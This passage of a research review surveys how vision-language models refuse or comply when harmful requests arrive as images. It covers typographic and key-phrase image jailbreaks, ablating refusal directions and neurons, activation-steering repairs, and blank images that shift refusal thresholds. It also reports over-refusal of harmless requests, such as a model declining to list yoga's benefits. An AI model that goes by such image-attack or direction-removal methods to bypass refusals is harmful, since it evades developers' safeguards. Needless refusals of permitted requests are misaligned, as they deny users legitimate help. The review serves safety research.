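Attack success rates rose steeply between the 6-pixel and 10-pixel fonts, then changed little at larger sizes. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate that the models begin to read the text reliably at around 8 to 10 pixels. Poor legibility is therefore unlikely to explain why, at 20 pixels, image attacks succeeded much less often than text attacks on GPT-4o and Claude.

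The researchers also looked for a way to predict whether an image would work without sending it to the model under attack. They used separate embedding models, which convert both text and images into vectors so that items with similar meanings have similar vectors. For a prompt with text vector t and image vector v, they scaled both vectors to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

d = ‖v/‖v‖ − t/‖t‖‖

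For vectors of length 1, the distance d and the cosine similarity c are related by d² = 2 − 2c, so a distance of 0 means the two vectors point the same way. With JinaCLIP, one of the embedding models, the average distance between the typed prompt and the image of the text fell from 1.265 at a text size of 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, which corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from 0.20 to 0.41.

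Across the twelve font sizes, shorter distances correlated with higher success rates on every model. The correlations were between −0.71 and −0.80 using JinaCLIP, and between −0.81 and −0.93 using a second embedding model from the Qwen family.

These correlations depend heavily on the smallest fonts. Without the 6-pixel and 8-pixel results, the published averages for JinaCLIP give correlations of 0.21 for GPT-4o, 0.80 for Claude, −0.13 for Mistral and −0.57 for Qwen3-VL. On Claude, success was then higher at greater distances, mainly because its highest rate was at 10 pixels. Ten sizes with similar success rates are too few to establish a new pattern, but they show that the distance mostly distinguished legible from illegible text.

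Distorting the images produced similar results. Heavy blur increased the JinaCLIP distance from 1.110 to 1.244 and cut the success rate from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral. Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate on Claude and Mistral but had no effect on GPT-4o. Blur and rotation can both make text harder to read, so these tests also do not show whether the drops came from embedding distance or legibility.

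Distance does not reliably predict which legible prompts a model will refuse. GPTFuzz prompts had the shortest average distance of the four kinds, at 1.07, but none succeeded as images on GPT-4o. TAP prompts averaged 1.12 and succeeded 38.4% of the time. Distance also cannot explain why some models are more vulnerable than others, because an image has the same distance whichever model receives it.

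Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest using the distance between an image and its text as a low-compute warning sign for risky images. But a clear photograph of a recipe would also be close to its own text, so a short distance alone cannot identify harm. The calculation also requires a text for comparison, so a system that receives an unknown image would first have to extract its words or compare it with known attacks.

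### Moving only the key phrases

*Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that converts existing text tests into tests with images. The program shortens long prompts, finds the phrases that make a request harmful and moves them into an image as a numbered list. The typed prompt keeps the rest of the request and refers to each missing phrase by number. For a recipe request, the typed prompt might ask how to make "item 1" from "item 2", and the image would list "bread" and "flour".

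Downer and colleagues tested two versions each of LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5, which are older open models. They used four collections of prompts about cyberattacks, hate speech and dangerous medical advice, and a fifth of harmless tasks. On the harmless tasks, the models understood almost every typed prompt but noticeably fewer of the versions with images, and VILA-1.5 8B had the most trouble.

When the models understood a harmful prompt, they refused less often if its key phrases were in an image. Refusals fell most for medical requests, which the models had mostly refused as text. For some of the other collections, the models rarely refused even in plain text, so the refusal rate could not fall much.

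The harmless tasks are a useful control, but the image version also splits the sentence into numbered pieces, which could make its meaning less obvious even if the pieces were typed. A typed list with the same placeholders would show how much of the drop comes from the image. The conversion also left at least one harmful phrase in the typed prompt in a quarter of the 80 cases that a human reviewer checked.

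Downer and colleagues expect the leading commercial models to have less trouble understanding these prompts, but they did not test any. Results from Azulay and colleagues and from Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest the effect on refusal would also vary between such models.

### Developers' own tests

OpenAI regularly tests how its models respond to disallowed requests that combine text and images. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra generally gave safe responses more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as the corresponding GPT-5.6 models, except on erotic content, where they did significantly better.

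These tests compare one model with another, so they can show progress on images but not whether safeguards are still weaker for images than for text. To show that, OpenAI would have to report results for the same requests typed as text.

The card's jailbreak tests suggest results from older models may not apply to GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of a set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking earlier models, so those models look worse than they would on ordinary requests. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the improvement was not limited to familiar attacks. The card groups these results by subject and does not report how Astra handled attacks in images.

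The harmlessness chapter in one of Anthropic's system cards has sections on single requests, longer conversations, child safety, mental health and bias, but none on images. Some of the test prompts may still have contained images. No developer appears to have published a comparison of the same requests as text and as images for the latest Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

### Whether better reading helps the attacker

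The font-size experiment gives the most direct evidence of how legibility affects attack success, because it makes the text easier to read while keeping the model and prompt the same. Increasing the font size from 6 to 10 pixels raised attack success on all four models. The increase was only six points on GPT-4o but more than 58 on Mistral once it could read the text.

Leading models have little room to improve at reading clear printed text, but much more at interpreting drawn riddles and substitutions. The judges classified between 45% and 65% of the two Qwen models' responses in the substitution tests as misunderstandings. Azulay and colleagues warn that many attacks may be failing because the models' visual reasoning is limited, and that these attacks could become more effective as models improve.

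A model that reads images better may also recognize harm better. Azulay and colleagues' results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the symbol code illustrate how better reading could raise or lower full compliance. In the image version, the model fully complied in 13.5% of responses and misunderstood in 37.2%. If it learned to read every symbol but otherwise responded as it did when it understood the images, full compliance would rise to 13.5 / (100 − 37.2) = 21.5%. If it instead treated the decoded images as it treated the typed code, full compliance would fall to about 4%.

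The two Gemini models show that a more capable model need not be easier to break. Sent as images, the symbol code succeeded on 97.5% of requests with Gemini 3 Flash but only 14.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates for the replaced objects were much closer, at 52.0% and 45.6%, and the images succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro more than twice as often as the text version. The models differ in safety training as well as ability, so these results cannot show how much of the improvement came from better reading.

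## Whether text and images share one refusal mechanism

When Azulay and colleagues attacked Claude Haiku 4.5, the symbol code succeeded more often as images than as text, but the riddles succeeded less often as images. Success rates alone cannot explain why. The model might use the same internal process for harmful text and harmful images, with images giving it a weaker signal, or it might handle the two separately. Researchers have studied this question in open models, whose internal calculations they can record and change.

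### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. The vector's values at a given layer are the token's activations. The activations at the end of the prompt must contain whatever the model needs to begin its answer, so researchers usually look for signs of refusal there.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and averaged the activations in each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, as in the later analysis of code prompts by Liang and colleagues:

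r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They calculated r at every layer and several token positions, then kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

A difference of means only shows that two groups differ, so Arditi and colleagues also changed the activations. When they removed the component along r from every activation, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. When they added r at one layer, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

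These experiments show that activity along one direction can cause or prevent refusal in these models, though other directions may also contribute. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different sets of prompts. It adds and removes these directions to test whether they are relevant to refusal, but does not treat the results as proof that refusal depends on them. Arditi and colleagues also used only text, so their results do not show what happens with images.

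### Two accounts of refusal for images

On the first account, images and text share one refusal mechanism, but an image changes the activations that reach it. The model may then treat a harmful request in an image as less harmful than the same request in text. A refusal direction computed from text prompts should still help distinguish harmful images from harmless ones, and disabling the parts of the model that cause text refusals should also reduce refusals of images.

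Under the second account, a separate and weaker mechanism handles harm in images. A direction taken from text should then be of little use on images, and disabling the text mechanism should leave most image refusals in place.

If text and images share one refusal mechanism, a developer might be able to correct the effect of images using only text data about harm. Otherwise, the developer would probably need to train on harmful images.

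### How images shift activations

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested three models built on Vicuna with 1,110 harmful typed requests, each paired with a harmless image that the model did not need in order to answer. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave unsafe responses to 61.53% of the requests with their images and to 1.91% without them. When a written caption replaced the image, it gave unsafe responses to 5.52%, so the information in the image explained little of the increase.

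In a plot of the final-layer activations, prompts with images lay apart from prompts without them in all three models. To test whether this shift affected refusal, the researchers estimated it by giving the model each request with a meaningless image and again as text only. They then corrected the activations h for the original request and image:

h* = h + α(h_text − h_meaningless image)

The coefficient α sets the strength of the correction. When the correction was calculated separately for each request, LLaVA's rate of unsafe responses fell from 61.53% to 3.15%, and its accuracy on a set of science questions fell by about two points.

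This is causal evidence that changing the activations restores refusal, but the correction may do more than undo the image's effect. On a second set of prompts, all known jailbreaks, the corrected model gave unsafe responses 4.55% of the time, compared with 12.73% for the uncorrected model given text alone. If the correction had only cancelled the image's effect, the two rates should have been close.

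Zou and colleagues, whose probes trained on text labelled most unsafe image requests as safe, also measured the direction of the shift. They defined a safety direction s and an image shift m:

s = mean(harmless text) − mean(harmful text)

m = mean(requests with images) − mean(the same requests with captions)

A high cosine similarity between m and s means that adding an image moves a request towards the region where harmless text lies. Groups of harmful requests with higher similarity also had higher attack success rates. The evidence for this correlation is limited because the comparison has only four groups, and the researchers formed two of them by separating successful attacks from failed ones. They also developed a correction that removes only the part of m along s, and report that it made five models safer without harming general performance.

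Any large change to a model's activations might disrupt an attack, so these interventions need a control. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) compared subtracting the average shift caused by harmless images with subtracting a random vector of the same size. They tested 63 attacks that LLaVA-1.5 7B had refused as text, intervening at the model's middle layer. When the attacks included their images, the model refused 15.9% with no intervention, 61.9% with the image shift subtracted, and 15.9% with a random vector subtracted. Across five models and three layers in each, subtracting the image shift clearly outperformed subtracting a random vector in 13 of 15 cases.

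Those refusal rates come from a search for stock phrases at the start of the answer. When a language-model judge also counted softer refusals, the models refused between 81% and 95% of the image attacks even before any correction. Under this judge, the average gain from subtracting the shift fell from 41 percentage points to 8. Subtracting random vectors still had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters. But much of the 41-point gain came from a change in how the models worded their refusals.

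Harmless and attack images shifted the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in every case, so most of the shift seems to come from the presence of an image rather than its content. The shift's cosine similarity to a refusal direction taken from text averaged 0.35, which means that about 12% of its squared length (0.35²) lies along that direction. Images appear to affect the text refusal signal but mostly change other parts of the activations.

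### Applying a text direction to images

The most direct test of whether a refusal direction carries over from text to images comes from D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini's *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026). They derived a direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed instructions, keeping only the harmful ones the model refused and the harmless ones it answered. They then measured how closely activations for harmful and harmless pictures matched this direction.

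At first the direction hardly separated the two groups. In Gemma 3, both kinds of picture scored high on refusal. D'Incà and colleagues suspected that every image added a large common component that happened to point partly towards refusal. To estimate it, they averaged the activations for N images of random plain colors and subtracted the result from every activation:

μ_neutral = (1/N) Σ h(neutral image)

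h_centred = h − μ_neutral

After this step, harmful pictures moved towards the refused text and harmless ones towards the answered text. The separation improved in all three models analyzed.

An example with invented numbers shows why the raw activations are misleading. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the refusal direction is (1, 0), so an activation's refusal score is its first coordinate.

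| Image | Raw activation | Raw score | Raw cosine | Centred activation | Centred score | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (10, 10) | 10 | 0.71 | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined |
| Harmful | (12, 11) | 12 | 0.74 | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.89 |
| Harmless | (8, 11) | 8 | 0.59 | (−2, 1) | −2 | −0.89 |

All the raw scores are positive, so a rule that encouraged refusal whenever the score was above zero would make the model refuse everything. Centring puts zero between the two groups but leaves the gap between their scores at 4, because it subtracts the same vector from every activation. The raw activations already differed between the groups, but the common component masked the difference in any measure that depends on the zero point or on cosine similarity.

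Zou and colleagues reported that images make the model represent requests as safer, while D'Incà and colleagues found that images push activations towards refusal. These findings are compatible because they concern different models and because Zou and colleagues measured position relative to a boundary between harmful and harmless text. That boundary need not pass through zero, so an image activation can have a positive refusal score and still lie on the harmless side.

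D'Incà and colleagues used their finding to build a repair called MARS. At one layer, MARS pushes an activation further along the refusal direction if the centred activation has a positive refusal score, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The size of the push depends on the distance to the nearer of the two text averages. MARS needs no harmful images or further training.

They asked five models to caption harmful and harmless pictures. The table gives refusal rates for harmless pictures first and harmful ones second.

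| Model | Unmodified | MARS without centring | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% / 14.2% | 14.8% / 97.9% | 2.2% / 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% / 22.9% | 5.3% / 66.4% | 0.6% / 51.1% |

Without centring, Molmo2 refused nearly every picture, harmful or not. With centring, all five models refused harmful pictures far more often than harmless ones. Using eight neutral images gave almost the same results as using 128, which suggests that the common component is easy to estimate.

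The repair lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions with images, from 50.8% to 38.2%, while the other four models scored about the same as before. Even a poorly trained refusal mechanism can help. LLaVA-1.5 13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful typed instructions, but a direction based on those 33 raised its refusal rate for harmful pictures by 28.1 percentage points.

MARS also worked on HADES, a set of harmful images with written cues embedded in them. When a harmful typed request came with each image, the five unmodified models refused 76.6% to 96.5% of the time. With a neutral typed prompt, they refused 16.7% to 65.3% of the time, and MARS raised this to 59.2% to 99.5%. D'Incà and colleagues did not test MARS on harmless images with the same layout, so it may also have made the models refuse harmless writing in images.

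In these experiments, an image's activations along a direction learned from text correlated with whether the image was harmful, and pushing activations along that direction caused refusal, as it does for text. The experiments do not show that an unmodified model uses this direction to refuse images. Molmo2 refused almost no harmful pictures without this intervention, so the information about harm was present but had little effect on refusal.

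### Refusal signals across the layers

Azulay and colleagues measured activity along a refusal direction at each layer of Qwen3-VL-32B. In the later layers, this activity was strongest for harmful text and moderate for images of harmful objects. It was much lower when an ordinary object replaced the harmful one, as in an image of a banana in a toaster.

This order fits a shared mechanism that receives a weaker signal from images. But the measure was raw cosine similarity, which D'Incà and colleagues found misleading for a smaller model in the same family. The presence of any image could raise or lower the whole curve, so the gap between text and images is hard to interpret. The gap between the original and altered images is easier to interpret because both conditions include an image.

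Azulay and colleagues also translated the activations at each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. They used 20 images of dangerous objects and versions of those images with harmless objects substituted. Even after the substitution, words for the dangerous object remained likely in the middle and later layers, while words for the visible object became less likely and recovered only at the end. They suggest that the model infers the hidden meaning from the scene too late to trigger its refusal mechanism.

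They call the analysis preliminary, and it is correlational because they did not change the activations to see whether an earlier or stronger signal would produce a refusal. The two measurements also come from models of different sizes, so they do not show that the meaning appears after the refusal check in either model. As with the code prompts, low activity along the refusal direction may only reflect that the model is about to comply.

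### Refusal rates in ten open models

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* compares text and images in ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Developers built six of them by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model, and released the other four as natively multimodal. The researchers used 472 harmful requests, each in 24 versions that pair one of eight image conditions with one of three kinds of typed query.

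The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request shown as printed text, handwriting or a poster. The typed query was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless request, or a neutral request for the steps of the activity in the image. With the neutral query, only the image contained anything harmful. GPT-4o classified each response as refusal or compliance.

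| Model | Harmful request typed, no image | Neutral query, printed request in image | Neutral query, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
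| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

Eight of the ten models refused the printed request less often than the typed one. The largest drop was 17.5 points, for GLM, and the average change across all ten was a drop of about five points. Most of what these models learned about refusing typed requests therefore carried over to printed ones.

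Even the small drop may not come from the image. The typed version asks for something harmful directly, while the image version asks for the steps of an activity, and that wording could make a model more compliant. The researchers also kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which biases the comparison toward higher refusal of typed requests. It also leaves little room to detect small effects on those requests, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that even a blank image shifted the refusal signal and refusal together in three of five models.

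Every model refused the printed requests more often than the harmful pictures. The researchers conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read in the image. But a picture also specifies a request less exactly than a sentence does. A model shown a weapon may misunderstand the request and describe a legal activity, and the judge had no separate label for that.

Responses to the unrelated harmless queries are further evidence that the models react to writing. The models refused at most 6.1% of these queries without an image, but between 10.6% and 59.9% when the image contained a printed harmful request. Ordinary photographs also raised refusal rates, to as much as 37.1%, but eight of the ten models refused more often with the printed request than with a photograph. The experiment had no images of harmless writing, so part of the increase could be a reaction to any unexpected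 text.

### Neurons that affect refusal

The researchers then searched for the neurons behind these refusals. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes for each token. A model has about a million of them in the parts that the researchers searched, far too many to test one by one, so they worked in stages:

1. They recorded each model's activations on harmful prompts that it refused and harmless prompts that it answered. A simple classifier picked out roughly 2,000 neurons whose values differed most between the two.
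2. They took the 500 strongest candidates and replaced each neuron's value with its average on harmless prompts. They measured how much this lowered the probability that the answer would begin with a stock refusal phrase.
3. They compared each drop with the drops for 300 control neurons and kept the neurons whose effect was too large to be chance.
4. They fixed those neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the search twice, because other neurons can take over when the main ones stop working.

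The third step uses a standard score. If Δ is a neuron's average effect over 250 harmful prompts, and the control neurons have mean effect μ and standard deviation σ, then:

Z = (Δ − μ) / σ

With typed requests, the search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, with an average of 88, less than 0.01% of the total. In Qwen2.5-VL, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7. Fixing all of a model's text neurons at their average values on harmless requests lowered its refusal rate by 9 to 33 points on similar requests and by 2 to 21 points on a different collection of requests.

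For the visual search, the researchers used 2,417 harmful images with the neutral query and found between zero and nine neurons per model. Disabling these neurons lowered refusals of similar images by up to 40 points but had little consistent effect on other images. The neurons may have responded to features of the collection used in the search, which drew 82.5% of its harmful images from one source.

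Most of those images were photographs, so the small number of visual neurons is evidence about harmful scenes but only weak evidence about requests written in images. If models process such requests like typed text, the text neurons may matter more.

Because the search looked for changes in stock phrases, it could also favor neurons that control the wording of a refusal over those that control the decision to refuse. On the separate collection of typed requests, disabling Gemma's text neurons reduced stock refusal phrases by 23.5 points but judged refusals by only 2, so the model mostly kept refusing with different wording. In Qwen3-VL-2B the reductions were 22.5 and 21 points, so there the neurons affected the decision as well.

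### Five directions or fifty

The researchers also report that text refusal depends on about five directions in a model's activations and visual refusal on at least 50. To measure this, they found the directions that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, removed the top k of them at one layer, and counted the drop in responses containing a refusal phrase. For Qwen2.5-VL, they also removed k random directions as a comparison. The table gives the change in that model's refusal rate in percentage points.

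| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The effect of removing directions levels off after five for text but grows until 50 for images. Much of that growth also appears when random directions are removed. Beyond the random effect, removing one direction lowered image refusals by 25 points, removing five lowered them by 22, and removing 50 by 28. A single direction therefore accounts for most of the effect beyond chance, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that needs at least 50.

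The drop in image refusals grows more in other models. In Qwen3-VL-2B, it went from 7 points with five directions to 42 with 50. But the researchers report random controls only for Qwen2.5-VL, so an unknown part of that growth may come from general disruption.

The text result is also hard to interpret, because removing 100 directions left nearly all of Qwen2.5-VL's text refusals in place. Arditi and colleagues largely stopped refusals in other models by removing one direction, but they removed it at every layer. A model that loses the signal at only one layer may be able to restore it in later layers. The effect on text refusals levels off at five to seven points, which does not establish how many directions text refusal uses.

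### Disabling text neurons for harmful pictures

The experiment that best distinguishes the two accounts disables the text neurons, which were found using only typed requests, and then tests refusals of harmful pictures. If pictures relied on a separate mechanism, disabling these neurons should have made little difference.

With the neutral query, it lowered refusals of harmful pictures in nine of the ten models, by 9.2 to 32.7 points. The exception was GLM, which had refused only 10.4% of them to begin with. On average, refusals of pictures fell from about 65% to 46%. When the harmful request was typed, with or without an image, average refusals fell from about 92% to 49%. Roughly 30% of the refusals of pictures and 47% of the refusals of typed requests therefore depended on the text neurons.

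Disabling the visual neurons had no comparable effect. Of the eight models that had such neurons, six then refused pictures more often and two refused them less often.

This is causal evidence that text and images share at least part of a refusal mechanism, and it explains why a direction taken from text can improve refusals of images. The remaining refusals could come from a separate visual mechanism spread over many neurons, or from text neurons that the search missed.

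A model may also recognize harm in text and images separately, then use the same neurons to produce a refusal. Disabling those neurons would reduce refusals for both text and images, even though the model recognized harm in each differently. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found that directions that detect harm almost perfectly need not control refusal.

The researchers did not report the same test for requests written in images, the form that FigStep uses. If the model processes these requests like typed ones once it has recognized the text, disabling the text neurons should reduce refusals of both by a similar amount.

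## How a blank image changes refusal

In the activation experiments, harmless images and attack images pushed a model's internal state in similar directions, so much of the shift seemed to come simply from having an image present. If so, a blank image might also change refusal. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* tests this directly by attaching a plain white image to typed requests that never mention an image, and comparing the answers with those to the same requests sent alone.

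The requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. Of these, 655 were harmful and 1,319 were harmless but sounded risky, such as a question about inventing an online persona for a prank. The researchers tested 17 open models. Five have an optional reasoning mode, and the researchers tested these with it on and off, which gave 22 settings. Another open model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

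Most earlier studies of images and refusal used only harmful requests. If a model refuses fewer of these when an image is added, it may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or less willing to refuse anything. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure refusal rates for both kinds of request.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that each request gets an internal danger score and that the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. The scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres lie a distance d′ apart. If zero is the midpoint between the centres and c is the threshold, the refusal rates for harmful requests (H) and harmless requests (F) are:

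H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Its inverse is z, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Solving for the two unknowns gives:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The sensitivity d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The threshold c measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower c means more refusals.

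The table works this out for a version of LLaVA-1.5 called Clean.

| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | Text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (H) | 61.8% | 29.3% |
| Harmless requests refused (F) | 20.9% | 4.8% |
| z(H) | 0.30 | −0.54 |
| z(F) | −0.81 | −1.66 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Threshold c | 0.25 | 1.10 |

The threshold rose by 0.85, while sensitivity barely changed. The difference between the two refusal rates, the measure Zhang and colleagues used for look-alike characters, shrank from 40.9 to 24.5 points. That drop doesn't by itself show that the model became worse at recognizing harm, because a given threshold shift changes a rate less when the rate is already close to 0% or 100%, so the difference can shrink even when sensitivity stays the same.

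This reading assumes two bell curves of equal width. To check it without this assumption, the researchers counted how many requests went from answered to refused when the blank image was added, and how many went from refused to answered. In 14 settings, one change was clearly more common than the other for both harmless and harmful requests, and in all 14 it was the same change for both.

### Stricter and looser models

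The 95% interval for the change in threshold excluded zero in 17 of the 22 settings. The model refused more in ten of these and less in seven. The table shows some of the larger changes, with the text-only value first and the blank-image value second.

| Setting | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% / 74.1% | 90.1% / 96.8% | −0.73 | −0.34 |
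| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% / 15.6% | 76.9% / 92.5% | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Instruct version | 50.3% / 77.6% | 96.9% / 98.5% | −0.52 | −0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% / 4.2% | 48.2% / 23.8% | +0.29 | −0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Thinking version | 50.8% / 27.8% | 97.5% / 93.4% | +0.54 | +0.11 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9% / 3.0% | 90.7% / 71.0% | +0.95 | +0.36 |

Qwen3-VL-2B already refused most harmful requests, so its lower refusal threshold mainly caused over-refusal. It refused nearly three quarters of the harmless requests when they came with a blank white image.

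With the blank image, Pixtral refused half as many harmful requests as without it but about as many harmless ones, so it mostly became worse at telling them apart rather than shifting its threshold for refusal. Across all 22 settings, sensitivity, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, fell clearly in eight, rose clearly in three and showed no clear change in 11.

A blank image can push closely related models in opposite directions. The Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, while the Thinking version became looser by about the same amount. LLaVA-1.5 Clean also became looser, but LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, which had safety training with images, became stricter. These pairs suggest that later training helps set the direction, although the researchers do not claim to explain the differences.

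System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, also mainly shift the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. The average threshold was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, a difference of 0.25. The blank image moved the threshold by 0.42 on average, ignoring direction. The comparison is rough because the models and requests differed, but a blank image seems able to shift the threshold as much as an instruction about when to refuse.

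The main result does not depend much on the judge. A second judge model agreed with the first on 95.3% of about 86,000 answers and found a clear shift in 18 settings. The two judges agreed on the direction of all 16 shifts that were clear under both.

### Photographs, image size and filler text

To test whether something about the white rectangle itself mattered, the researchers replaced it with an everyday photograph, the same one for every request, and then with a rotation of twenty photographs. Across the 22 settings, the shifts in refusal from the single photograph had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the blank image, and the shifts from the twenty had a correlation of 0.93. But the twenty photographs changed refusal in Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct much less than the blank image did, and they clearly reduced it in GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off, which the blank image had hardly affected.

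Whether a blank image was present mattered more than its size or the number of images. The researchers tried smaller, larger and multiple blank images in 17 settings, 15 of which had shown a clear shift in refusal. None of the variants reversed the direction of the shift in those 15. In 11 of the 12 where a smaller image was available, it produced at least 77% of the standard image's effect.

An image also makes the input longer, by 194 to 4,160 tokens in these tests. To check whether length was the cause, the researchers sent neutral filler text with as many tokens as the image in 15 of the 17 settings where the blank image had clearly shifted the threshold. The filler had far less effect than the image in nine settings and the opposite effect in two. These 11 results are evidence that the presence of an image matters, and not just added length. In four settings, involving three models,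 the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image or further, so length could explain those shifts. The researchers did not test matched filler in the other two settings, but an unmatched passage of text moved the threshold more than the blank image did.

### Where the image acts

The researchers used four tests to find where in the processing the image takes effect. The first covered 19 settings in which the image followed the request. These language models process tokens from left to right, so an image in that position cannot change how the model processes the request itself. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings. The image can therefore change whether the model refuses without changing how it encodes the request.

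In the second test, the researchers left the image in the input but stopped all later tokens from attending to it, so those tokens could not take information from it. They ran this test on five models. The table gives refusal rates for harmful requests in three of them and for 100 harmless requests in the other two.

| Model | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
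| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off (harmful) | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean (harmful) | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed (harmful) | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct (harmless) | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct (harmless) | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking attention to the image tokens removed all or part of the effect in four models. Kimi-VL changed in the same direction, but with only 100 requests the change could be chance. In MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL, the block kept any information in the image from reaching the answer, yet refusals of harmless requests stayed about ten points above the text-only level. The remaining increase must come from the block itself or from the image tokens shifting the positions of later tokens.

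In the third test, the researchers measured the model's activity at the last input token, before the answer began, along a direction that separates refused from answered requests. This activity shifted in the same direction as refusal in three of the five models. The shift predicted 81% of the change in refusals of harmless requests in LLaVA-1.5 Clean and 56% in Qwen3-VL-8B. In MiMo-VL, it predicted about twice the actual change. The activity did not shift with refusal in Kimi-VL or LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, so the image must affect those two models in some way that this measurement does not capture.

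The last test changed the activations of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, using the method of Yin and colleagues. The researchers averaged the change that the blank image made to the activations at the last input token, halfway through the network. Adding this average change to the activations for 100 harmless requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it when the image was present lowered them from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

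Intervening at this single token reproduced about half of the image's effect. This shows that the altered state is enough to cause refusals, but not what the image contributed to that state. This model was more often about to refuse when the image was present, so the average change may contain a good deal of ordinary refusal activity, which would raise refusals whatever its source.

### The dispute over text and images

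*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* also included blank images in its search for refusal neurons, and concluded that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". The blank-image researchers call this conclusion incorrect. Part of the disagreement comes from which requests each study used.

The neuron study used harmful requests that most of its models refused when sent as text, and harmless ones that models almost always answered. When a refusal rate is already near 100% or 0%, even a large change in the threshold for refusing may alter it by only a few points. The blank-image study used harmless requests that many models refuse some of the time. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which both studies tested, show how much the choice of requests matters.

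| Requests sent to Qwen3-VL-8B | Text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, neuron study | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Harmful, blank-image study | 96.9% | 98.5% |
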